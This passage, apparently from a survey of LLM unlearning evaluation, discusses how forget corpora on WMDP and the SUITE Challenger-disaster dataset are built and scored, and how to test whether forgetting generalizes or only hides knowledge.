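If unlearning worked fact by fact, discarding most of the forget corpus should greatly reduce the effect. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested this on Zephyr with random samples of the WMDP forget sets. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget questions, then on MMLU:

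| Forget text | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% / 58.5% | 64.7% / 58.5% | 44.5% / 58.5% | 44.5% / 58.5% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% / 56.7% | 27.5% / 54.1% | 26.7% / 57.9% | 32.8% / 57.2% |
| Full set | 30.5% / 57.5% | 25.9% / 52.2% | 26.4% / 57.9% | 31.8% / 56.8% |

A random 5% sample worked about as well as the full set with both methods. Three elaborate ways of choosing the sample, including one that picked the text the model had memorized best, were hardly better than random selection. The small samples needed more passes through the data, however. With RMU on biology, a 1% sample needed more than 70 passes to match one pass through the full set.

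Pal and colleagues suggest that the documents are so redundant that a few can stand in for the rest. That is plausible for a subject's vocabulary and main themes, but it is less plausible that 5% of the documents contain the specific answers to most of 1,273 biology questions. The result is therefore strong evidence that facts aren't removed one by one, but it doesn't by itself rule out generalization, since a method that generalizes well would also need few examples.

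Their next experiment supports the disabling explanation. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, deleted everything else from the samples, and ran RMU on the remaining words. This produced most of the fall in biology accuracy, although it took 300 passes. The words stayed in their original order, so some associations between them survived, but a list of keywords contains very few facts.

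They also asked the unlearned models to continue a passage from the forget set about bacteria that cause urinary infections. The models trained on the full set, the 5% sample and the keywords all produced nonsense. A model that had only lost some facts about these bacteria should still be able to write a coherent sentence. The passage is also routine medicine, so failing on it is collateral damage.

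Poor coverage can therefore make hazardous and benign knowledge look more entangled than they are, in the same way that answer shortcuts can. An experimenter who aims for a score near chance has to train until the model fails across the whole subject.

### Writing the corpus from the questions

An experimenter can guarantee coverage by generating the forget corpus from the questions. Sondej and Yang selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and generated three simple sentences for each. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, neither gradient difference nor circuit breaking lowered accuracy by more than one point, even though the corpus covered every question. These methods apparently need to disrupt the model more broadly to lower accuracy substantially.

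A later experiment suggests why. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) wrote 567 sentences for 189 biology questions and examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations on them. The strongest activation patterns corresponded to general words such as "virus" and "RNA" and also occurred on benign text. With existing methods, 33% to 41% of the weight changes they analysed went into the 50 strongest patterns, compared with about 6% with their own method, which suppresses those patterns before each update. Targeting the updates better may therefore reduce some of the damage without changing the corpus.

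If the forget corpus is written from the test questions, the score can't show whether the method would remove hazardous knowledge that no question covers. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* first lists 25 facts about each topic, then derives both the training and test questions from that list. This makes coverage clear from the start, but for a hazardous topic, experts would have to agree on the list.

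### An audit of coverage

For an existing corpus, an experimenter could measure coverage as follows:

1. **Fix the text.** Audit the passages that the run actually uses. Pal and colleagues note that RMU originally used only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles, which is less than one for every two biology questions. *TULIP* (2026) used 5,000 biology papers and 1,000 cybersecurity documents. Coverage of the full corpus would overstate coverage in either experiment.
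2. **Sample the questions at random.** With 200 questions per subject, the 95% interval for coverage is at most about seven points either way. Include questions without a keyword match, and leave out those that models can answer from the choices alone.
3. **Separate facts from skills.** Put questions that ask the reader to interpret code or data in their own group, because no passage can state their answers.
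4. **Find supporting passages.** Search by meaning as well as by keyword, using the question and its correct answer, and keep the ten closest passages. Repeat the search with a wrong answer. If the wrong answers find equally close passages, the search is detecting the topic and not the fact.
5. **Label each question.** Use "direct" if a passage states the answer, "related" if it teaches something that would help a reader work the answer out, and "absent" if the search finds neither. Two experts should label independently, without seeing the model's scores. Publish the labels but not the passages, since a list of hazardous answers with their sources would itself be dangerous.
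6. **Report the scores by label.** For each label, give accuracy before and after unlearning and the share of above-chance accuracy lost.

A sample of 200 may contain too few direct questions for the last step. If only 20 were direct, the standard error of their accuracy could be as high as 11 points, compared with 5 for 100 direct questions. Labelling extra questions that match keywords would help, but if only one match in five is genuine, finding 100 would mean reading about 500. The experimenter should use these extra questions only for the scores, because including them in the coverage estimate would bias it upwards.

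If accuracy falls sharply on questions the forget corpus answers directly and barely changes on questions whose answers are absent from it, the method removed roughly what the corpus contained. If accuracy falls about equally sharply on both, the method either generalized beyond the corpus or disabled the model on the whole subject. The experimenter should then add a word from the forget corpus to unrelated questions and read some open-ended answers before calling the result forgetting.

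## A worked example: matched sets for the Challenger disaster

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg and colleagues avoid gaps in coverage by writing all their forget questions from a fixed list of facts. Their dataset is called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events). Its main example is the Challenger disaster of January 1986, when a US space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The goal is to remove a model's knowledge of the disaster while keeping everything else it knows, including other facts about the shuttle.

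### Twenty-five facts, three ways to ask

Gemini 3 Pro drafted 25 facts about the disaster, and the team checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Five identify the event as a whole and 20 cover details. Each fact contains one piece of information, and the answer is usually one to four words long.

The drafting instructions also rule out questions that a model could answer by choosing between left and right, and questions that cover more than the disaster. For example, "Who piloted the Challenger?" could refer to any of the shuttle's missions, so the question has to specify the final flight. The model should retain its knowledge of who piloted the earlier flights.

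Each fact becomes a direct question, a reverse question that gives the detail and asks for the event, and an indirect question that never names the shuttle. The table shows all three for one fact, followed by examples from the retain set:

| Set | Kind | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Training and scoring |
| Forget | Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Training and scoring |
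| Forget | Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | Scoring only |
| Retain | Same shuttle | In what year did Space Shuttle Challenger perform its first flight? | Training and scoring |
| Retain | Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? | Training and scoring |
| Retain | Same word | Which American automaker produces the muscle car model named Challenger? | Training and scoring |
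| Retain | Nothing shared | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | Training and scoring |

The retain questions used for scoring are always different from those used for training. The forget questions cover the same facts in both, but with different wording. The team expanded each forget question into 15 variants (ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for scoring, so a method can't succeed just by suppressing one model's style.

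Holding back the indirect questions tests whether forgetting extends to a kind of question the model never saw in training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared single-step questions with six kinds of multi-step question, using six unlearning methods on three models. Forgetting varied widely between the kinds of question, and tests that use the kinds researchers usually use could substantially overestimate it.

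### One revealing answer is enough

A fact counts as forgotten only if no wording reveals it. The rule comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In SUITE, the share of facts that a model still reveals is:

$$Q=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\;\max_{w\in W_i} r_i(w)$$

W_i is the set of wordings for fact i, and r_i(w) is 1 if the model's answer to wording w contains the fact and 0 otherwise. Each fact has about 45 wordings, with 15 variants of each of three kinds of question. The model answers each wording twice, once with a few retain questions in front of it and once without, so it has about 90 chances to reveal the fact. The retain score is a plain average.

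This is a sensible standard for removal, since a user needs only one wording that works, but it also magnifies the effect of rare false alarms. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, or of misleading the judge, about 60% of the facts would count as remembered. Real attempts aren't independent, and some models in the experiment scored 0%, so false alarms must be rare when a model clearly refuses, though they could be more common when it rambles.

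The judge is a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Peleg and colleagues tested how well it recognises gibberish. For the forget and retain questions, however, they rely on the check by Singh and colleagues, who used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same scoring rule must also apply to the original model. When Singh and colleagues scored 15 paraphrases of each question instead of a single version, measured knowledge rose by up to 43% in the unlearned models and by 31% in the original. Comparing an unlearned model's worst case with the original's single-question score would make removal look less effective than it was.

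### Sixteen tiers of neighbours

Most of the retain set consists of questions on 16 topics, which Gemini 3 Pro arranged in tiers from closest to most distant and the team checked by hand:

| Tiers | Topics | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | Training and scoring |
| 1–5 | Columbia disaster, Apollo 1 fire, Chernobyl, Apollo 13, Voyager 2 at Uranus | Training and scoring |
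| 6–10 | Test flights of the shuttle Enterprise, launch of the Mir space station, Hindenburg, Halley's Comet in 1986, Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse | Training and scoring |
| 11–15 | Deepwater Horizon, launch of the Hubble telescope, Three Mile Island, Apollo 11, International Space Station | Scoring only |

Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for scoring. The last five tiers have 25 each and test whether protection spreads to topics that the retain training left out.

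The order of the tiers is only a rough guide to distance from the Challenger disaster. The launch of the Hubble telescope, which a space shuttle carried into orbit, is two tiers further away than the collapse of a bridge in 1940. A later section covers ways to measure distance instead of judging it. The original Llama 3.2 3B answered 44% of the tier 0 questions correctly, 33% of those in tiers 1 to 10 and 65% of those in tiers 11 to 15, so each tier's score needs to be compared with its own starting score, not with the raw scores of other tiers.

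The other retain questions test whether a method relies on shortcuts. A method that damages answers to every question beginning "How many seconds after" will do badly on the question about Usain Bolt, and a method that reacts to the word "Challenger" will do badly on the one about the car. Chang and Lee's results on famous people had already shown that sentence form can matter more than subject.

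### What an older design misses

To find out what the extra questions add, Peleg and colleagues built a simpler set from SUITE's own questions, copying the design of Singh and colleagues' Less Prominent Facts dataset. The simpler set has only direct forget questions, draws its retain questions only from tiers 1 to 5, and scores retention with reworded training questions. Both sets cover the same 25 facts, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the results are for a reconstruction and not for Less Prominent Facts itself.

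Three of the methods are new here. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints. JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget questions and to keep its original predictions on retain questions. Both of its losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

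This divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient is close to zero while the refusal is still very unlikely, so the first forgetting updates don't overwhelm the retain loss. JensUn++, the new paper's method, replaces "No idea" with a full-sentence refusal. It also trains the model to switch to that refusal partway through a correct answer. Without this training, the model still revealed 48% of the facts instead of none.

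The team trained Llama 3.2 3B on the simpler set with each method, then scored every model both ways:

| Method | Facts revealed, older scoring | Facts revealed, SUITE, direct and indirect | Facts revealed, SUITE, any wording | Tiers 1–5, reworded training questions | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 16% | 44.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
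| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% | 76.5% | 20.8% | 16% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 46.4% | 24.0% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 26.1% | 37.6% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 24.1% | 32.0% | 0% |

SUITE's scoring shows that three of the methods left at least 92% of the facts recoverable, although under the older scoring every method appears to have removed most of the knowledge with little or no damage.

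NPO's 96% comes mostly from the reverse questions, which all have the same answer, the name of the shuttle or the disaster. Challenger is one of only two shuttles lost in flight, so a model could give that name without retaining the detail in the question. NPO's score of 28% on the other two kinds of question is probably a better estimate of how many details survived. The reverse results still show that the model connects the name with the event, which the older scoring did not detect.

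RMU's failure is harder to explain away, because the RMU model revealed 4% of the facts on direct questions but 80% on direct and indirect questions combined. The team also asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". It produced nonsense every time, but gave plausible answers when they wrote "challenger" instead. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail on the capitalized word, which the indirect and reverse questions don't contain.

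The retain columns are similarly misleading. After training with NPO, the model's score on tiers 1 to 5 almost tripled on reworded training questions but fell by 15 points on new questions about the same topics. The model had learned the answers it was trained on but lost other knowledge of those topics.

### Training on the matched sets

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same model on SUITE. In this table, the retain score is the average over all of SUITE's retain questions:

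| Method | Facts revealed, simpler training set | Facts revealed, SUITE training set | Retain score, simpler training set | Retain score, SUITE training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7 | 49.1 |
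| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With only 25 facts, the gap between 4% and 0% is a single fact. The large changes for NPO and PDU are much more convincing.

The tier 0 scores are the most direct evidence of entanglement. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 11 of the 25 scoring questions about the shuttle. After JensUn++ training on the simpler set, it answered none. After training on SUITE with the same method, it answered nine, and forgetting was slightly better. Of the 44 percentage points lost with the simpler set, 36 therefore came from the choice of data, and at most eight from entanglement that any method would face. The learning rate was somewhat lower in the SUITE run, which may account for a little of the difference. An experimenter who used only the simpler set could have concluded that knowledge of the disaster can't be removed without removing knowledge of the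 spacecraft.

The improvement in gradient difference's retain score, from 23.8 to 45.2, is less clearly due to the data. The team tuned the settings separately for each training set, and gradient difference ran on SUITE with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the relative weight on the retain loss, both of which should reduce damage. The team also chose the SUITE settings using the same Challenger scores that appear in the table, which may make the SUITE runs look slightly better than they are.

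The comparison is closer for NPO, because one of its tuning runs on SUITE used nearly the same settings as the run on the simpler set. The model revealed 16% of the facts after the SUITE run and 96% after the other, which supports the claim that better data improves forgetting. But the SUITE run's retain score was only 33.1, compared with 40.8 for the simpler set. NPO reached 39.8 on SUITE only after the team tripled the weight on the retain loss.

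Peleg and colleagues' conclusion that training data matters at least as much as the choice of method is too strong as a general rule, but it holds up well for knowledge closely related to the target. JensUn++ with the simpler data matched or beat gradient difference, NPO and PDU with SUITE's data on both forgetting and retention, and RMU left every fact recoverable even after training on SUITE's data. No method trained on the simpler set, however, kept more than four of the 11 correct answers about the shuttle.

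It is less clear which parts of SUITE do the work. The team retrained JensUn++ without each type of extra retain question in turn:

| Retain training data | Retain score | Same sentence form | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SUITE | 50.5 | 32% | 62% |
| Without same-form questions | 48.5 | 30% | 64% |
| Without general knowledge | 50.0 | 33% | 66% |
| Without same-word questions | 49.5 | 31% | 68% |

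Forgetting was complete in every run, and the differences are small. The same-word score was highest without training on same-word questions, although the paper describes that training as essential. The tier 0 questions also contain the word "Challenger", as the team points out, so training on them may have the same effect.

The order of the training examples might matter too. SUITE pairs every retain question with a forget question in the same format, so that the model has to tell them apart by content. Without pairing, the share of facts revealed rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU, but all three methods kept slightly more retain knowledge. A paired run of gradient difference at a lower learning rate gave almost the same result as the unpaired run, with 40% of facts revealed and a retain score of 45.8 against 46.2. Part of the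 effect of pairing may therefore be stronger removal, which an experimenter could also get by changing other settings.

### Other topics, other models

SUITE covers three more topics: the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and the legal guardianship (conservatorship) of Britney Spears. The last two resemble a privacy request, because the model should forget sensitive details about a person but keep the person's career. The team removed all four topics, either one after another or all at once, from three models. Each cell gives the share of facts that the model still revealed, first for sequential removal and then for joint removal:

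| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient difference | 38% / 38% | 6% / 36% | 61% / 53% |
| NPO | 29% / 35% | 36% / 62% | 5% / 43% |
| PDU | 33% / 62% | 15% / 64% | 3% / 38% |
| JensUn | 14% / 8% | 4% / 20% | 2% / 4% |
| JensUn++ | 3% / 8% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 10% |

Only the two JensUn methods did well throughout. After sequential removal on Qwen, the retain scores of NPO and PDU fell from 52.0 to about 30, although their forgetting results look excellent. JensUn++'s retain score fell by one to three points in the sequential runs. In those runs, unfamiliar phrasings, including questions in French and Spanish, raised the share of revealed facts by at most two points for any method.

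After sequential removal from Llama, the judge classified 84% of answers to forget questions as gibberish for gradient difference, 77% for JensUn and none for JensUn++. A clean refusal is better for users than gibberish, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

Another risk of removing topics one after another is that training on a new topic could bring back an old one. This did not happen with JensUn++ on Llama. After the fourth removal, the model revealed none of the facts about the first three topics and 12% of those about Spears, the last one. With JensUn, the model revealed no Challenger facts when the team targeted that topic alone, but it revealed 24% of them after the full sequence. The single-topic run was also shorter, so the later topics may not explain all of the difference.

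Peleg and colleagues chose the Salem witch trials as an isolated episode that a model should be able to lose with few side effects, yet three methods did worst on it. After NPO was used to remove the topics from Llama one after another, the model revealed nothing on reverse questions about the other three topics but 80% on those about Salem. The team had tuned the methods only on the Challenger disaster, so their settings may not suit Salem. The reverse questions about Salem may also be easier to guess, because a model that still knows about witch hunts and colonial America could name Salem from the context alone.

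### Adapting the design to a hazard

Most of SUITE's structure would work for hazardous knowledge. For a dangerous virus, tier 0 could cover its symptoms and the history of its vaccine, and further tiers could cover related viruses and then general biology. A question about computer viruses would share only the word "virus" with the target. Experts could also reserve one kind of question for scoring, as SUITE does with its indirect questions.

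The main obstacle is listing the facts. A weapons domain has no agreed set of 25 facts, and part of the danger lies in combining facts or in practical skill, neither of which fits in a four-word answer. Singh and colleagues think removing a whole concept is much harder than removing separate facts, and they doubt that a small set of questions can test it. Experts could still list the facts for one narrow part of a domain, keep the forget set private and publish the retain set.

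Counting a fact as retained if any wording reveals it also requires questions that are hard to guess. On a four-choice test like WMDP, a model guessing independently on 15 wordings of a question would get at least one right about 99% of the time, so almost every fact would appear to survive. An experimenter would need open-ended questions and a judge who can recognise a hazardous answer.

The ranking of methods may not carry over either. RMU failed on SUITE at every setting that left the model usable, but it lowers WMDP scores more than most methods do. In WMDP experiments it trains on long documents and appears to disrupt a whole subject, whereas SUITE requires removing 25 facts while retaining closely related ones. The models tested also had at most nine billion parameters, and a larger model may be able to recall the same fact in more ways.

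Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) adapted part of the idea to WMDP in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, using categories in place of facts. They had GPT-5.2 extract 25 categories from the hazardous questions in each subject and write four safe questions close to each category, for a total of 100 each in biology and cybersecurity. After RMU removed biology from Zephyr-7B, the model's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 57.6% on MMLU and from 72.0% to 69.2% on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but from 98% to 47% on the new biology questions.

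The new questions evidently detect damage that MMLU's biology questions miss, but they may be less advanced than intended or contain clues to the answers, because Zephyr originally got 98% of them right, compared with 66% of WMDP's biology questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but Diamant and colleagues found that checking the biology ones would take too much of specialists' time. Four questions per category are also too few to show which parts of the neighbouring knowledge a model lost.

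## Testing whether forgetting reaches beyond the forget corpus

Nobody can list every dangerous fact the way a privacy request lists the records to delete, and some facts that experts could list are too sensitive to put in a corpus. Unlearning therefore removes a hazard only if the forgetting spreads from the examples in the corpus to the dangerous knowledge that the corpus leaves out.

Barez and colleagues rank unlearning targets by how hard they are to trace to particular training examples. Individual records are the easiest. General knowledge is harder because it is spread over many documents, and dual-use knowledge is harder still because its danger depends on context. Capabilities are the hardest because they come from combining many ordinary skills. A forget corpus can contain all of a person's records, but only a sample of the data behind the other targets.

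Forgetting can extend beyond that sample in three ways, and each needs its own test:

| Test | Questions to use | What a fall in score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in other words | Rewordings, indirect questions, other formats | The method removed more than a phrase |
| Other facts about the same hazard | Questions whose answers appear in no forget document | Forgetting covers facts that nobody listed, or the model now fails on the whole subject |
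| Other hazards | Questions on a hazardous subject with no forget corpus | Forgetting spread to another hazard, or the model is damaged in general |

The indirect questions about the Challenger disaster are an example of the first test. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need another check, because they could reveal a hazardous fact in the reasoning and still choose the wrong answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) therefore scores both the reasoning and the final answers on WMDP.

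### Other facts about the same hazard

While preparing WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on these questions and on the public set, before and after RMU. Its accuracy on the public set fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the withheld questions was close to this both times. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

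With 122 questions, the margin of error is eight or nine points either way, so a drop of about 30 points is too large to be chance. For this model and this method, scores on the public questions were a good guide to scores on the more dangerous ones. But Li and colleagues call this a correlation, and it rests on one model measured twice. If a method disrupted the whole subject, scores on almost any two tests of biological hazards would fall together.

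A stronger check would include methods that remove only part of the knowledge. Li and colleagues had already tested three other methods on Zephyr, with public biology scores from 43.8% to 59.5%. Scoring those models on the withheld questions would have shown whether the public set also predicts partial forgetting. It would also help to test more models, because *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that the relative effectiveness of methods depended partly on the model and the hazard, with a reversal in cybersecurity.

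The withheld questions may also be less independent of the forget corpus than they look. The corpus includes the source papers for the biology questions, and the withheld questions came from the same writing process, so the corpus may include some of their source papers too. If so, the test partly measures whether the model forgot facts that the corpus contains.

Other experiments give better evidence that forgetting spreads within a subject. Zhu and colleagues generated textbooks from a single word, and unlearning with them lowered Mistral's WMDP biology score as much as unlearning with the expert papers did, even though the textbooks weren't based on the questions' sources. Pal and colleagues got similar results from unlearning with 5% of the corpus and with all of it. When they averaged the weights of the two resulting models in various proportions, the WMDP score stayed about the same,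 which suggests that both corpora had changed the model in much the same way.

Forgetting from a small corpus may be less durable, however. When Pal and colleagues later trained some of their models on ordinary mathematics problems, those that had unlearned from a small sample regained more of the hazardous knowledge than those that had unlearned from the full corpus. Two corpora can therefore give equal scores before further training even if the forgetting from one is less durable.

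### Other hazards

Li and colleagues did not target chemistry for forgetting, so WMDP's chemistry questions can also test whether forgetting spreads to another hazard. Zephyr scored 45.8% on them both before and after RMU. Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4%, losing about 10% of its above-chance accuracy, and Mixtral-8x7B fell from 55.2% to 54.7%, losing about 2%.

Such small losses are good for precision, but they also mean a developer can't expect removing two hazards to protect much against a third. Each hazard probably needs its own forget corpus, and developers won't have one for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

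A test with open-ended requests gave a similar result. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBENCH*, wrote 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six sciences, using terms that official regulations classify as hazardous. A language model judged whether each reply violated a safety policy. The table shows the share of replies that did so before and after RMU:

| Science | Zephyr-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
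|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0% → 87.0% | 79.2% → 57.2% |
| Chemistry | 75.0% → 77.8% | 67.0% → 65.8% |
| Medicine | 91.0% → 90.6% | 84.2% → 83.2% |
| Pharmacology | 98.0% → 97.8% | 96.0% → 97.4% |
| Physics | 91.4% → 92.2% | 77.4% → 80.4% |
| Psychology | 93.6% → 92.4% | 79.6% → 80.8% |

Only the biology rates clearly improved. The other rates changed by at most three points, which could be noise with 500 requests per science. The rates for medicine and pharmacology hardly changed, even though both fields overlap with biology.

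Chemistry was probably never an unlearning target in the models Jiang and colleagues tested, although they describe it as one of the removed subjects. Their MMLU scores for the two RMU models are identical to those Li and colleagues published for models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity. The chemistry result therefore probably shows how far forgetting spreads from one hazard to another, not a failure to unlearn a targeted subject.

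The biology results also show that a WMDP score is a weak guide to a model's replies. RMU removed more than four-fifths of both models' above-chance accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, yet the violation rate fell by 6 percentage points for Zephyr and 22 for Mixtral. A reply can violate a policy without containing accurate information, and only 0.2% of the requests are mainly for facts. Many are for misleading or harmful writing, which a model can produce without expert knowledge. SoSBENCH is therefore useful for testing whether unlearning makes a model behave more safely, but it is a poor test of whether the model has lost particular facts.

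### Erased or only hidden

An unlearning method can lower a model's scores on facts outside the forget corpus without erasing anything from the weights. This happens if the method teaches the model to fail on a whole subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the two apart. They first defined erasure. Suppose a fact could have turned out differently, such as the World Health Organization being founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has erased the fact, the final weights should not depend on which answer was true:

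$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Y is the answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with facts that are independent of one another, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They unlearned all the facts, divided them into five parts, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Since the four parts contain no clues to the fifth, any knowledge that returns must have stayed in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

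$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the fifth part}}$$

Unlearning hid most of the knowledge from pretraining rather than removing it. The recovery rate for this knowledge was at least 88% with every method tested, including RMU and gradient difference, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retain questions by no more than 5%.

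The 88% includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the original accuracy above chance and still most of the knowledge.

The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35%, not far above guessing, for both gradient difference and training on wrong answers. This is another reason not to rely on stand-ins taught by fine-tuning.

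The main objection is that retraining may teach the model something new. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on some invented authors, its accuracy rose on others. They also found that the amount regained depended on the format of the retraining text. As a control for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger trained a model that had never seen any of them on four of the five parts. It reached only 31.2% on the fifth, so training on the other four taught it little about that part. Real hazardous facts are harder to separate. For WMDP, Deeb and Roger had to filter out questions that tested skills or shared information with other questions, and some connections may remain.

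Later methods do better on this test, though not consistently. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divided the facts in the same way. One variant of RMU lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score to 28.0%, but retraining raised it back to 50.5%. In biology, the best combination of methods lowered the score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger's 88% therefore reflects the methods of 2024 rather than a limit on unlearning.

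A low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so restoring some facts might not restore the others. Their test also can't assess a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide it into independent facts.

### Rebuilding a capability from benign pieces

Erasing every hazardous fact might not remove the hazardous capability. Barez and colleagues argue that a capability differs from a piece of knowledge because it comes from combining many pieces, often from different fields. Each piece may be harmless and useful. A model that has lost a hazardous procedure could still work it out from the benign knowledge it retains, just as it could reconstruct a software attack from basic programming concepts.

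If this is right, a forget corpus of hazardous documents contains the wrong text. Adding the benign pieces would extend the corpus to ordinary science, and unlearning would then damage the knowledge the retain set is supposed to protect. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice them in its own work.

Barez and colleagues make their case with arguments and examples, but experiments have tested a simpler version with harmless facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the removal of a fact "deep" only if nobody could deduce the fact from what the model still knows:

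$$K\setminus U \;\nvdash_{R}\; k$$

Here k is the target fact, K is all of the model's knowledge before unlearning, U is the knowledge it lost, and R is a set of deduction rules. Unlearning often fails to meet this standard. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model appeared to have forgotten that one company owned a building in Toronto, but it retained the facts that this company owned a second company and that the second company owned the building.

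Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a way to block such deductions without removing every related fact. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model could deduce this from two facts, that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father, but removing either one breaks the chain. The method searches for the chains that support a target and then chooses the cheapest set of facts C that breaks all of them:

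$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}c(t)$$

The penalty c(t) for removing fact t is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts with low confidence.

They tested this on relations from the Harry Potter novels with two models and 100 targets each. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization with a retain loss. "Chains weakened" measures how far the model lost the supporting facts, and "nearby answers kept" is the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same. The highest possible value of each is 1, and the first falls below 0 if the model becomes more confident in the supporting facts:

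| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B, chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B, nearby answers kept | Qwen3.5 27B, chains weakened | Qwen3.5 27B, nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and cheapest set | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing every supporting fact weakened almost all the chains in Gemma but changed most of its nearby answers. Removing the least disruptive set of facts changed far fewer nearby answers but left many chains fairly strong. The trade-off was much better on Qwen. The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more of the chains behind the additional targets.

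No forget corpus can fully answer Barez and colleagues' argument, because nobody can list every route to a capability. The best reply is that unlearning only has to remove one necessary piece from each route, rather than every benign piece. Preferably, that piece is a specialized one that few benign users need. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning when they wrote questions about the components of a cyberweapon. They also suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model, which would reduce the loss when a removed piece has legitimate uses.

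This reply is probably stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. Many biological facts come from experiments whose results a model can't deduce from general principles alone. A model that understands programming can work through unfamiliar code step by step and, if it has the tools, test its conclusions. The reply also gets weaker as models get better at reasoning, because they can fill larger gaps in their knowledge.

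*Exclusive Unlearning* takes another approach by removing everything except chosen abilities. But its experiments kept medicine and mathematics, and a model that retains medical knowledge also retains much of the knowledge relevant to biological hazards.

### Holding out facts and topics

An experimenter has to plan these tests before collecting the forget corpus, because a document used in training can't later serve as evidence that forgetting spreads. The following steps would cover most of them:

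1. **Hold out whole subtopics.** Random questions often share sources with the questions that remain. WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories, so an experimenter could build a corpus for five, test on the sixth, and repeat with a different category held out. With 228 questions, the size of several categories, the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. The forget papers would first need sorting by category, with any paper that covers the held-out one removed.
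2. **Hold out one hazard completely.** Chemistry can serve this purpose when the targets are biology and cybersecurity. Add an unrelated benign subject to check for general damage.
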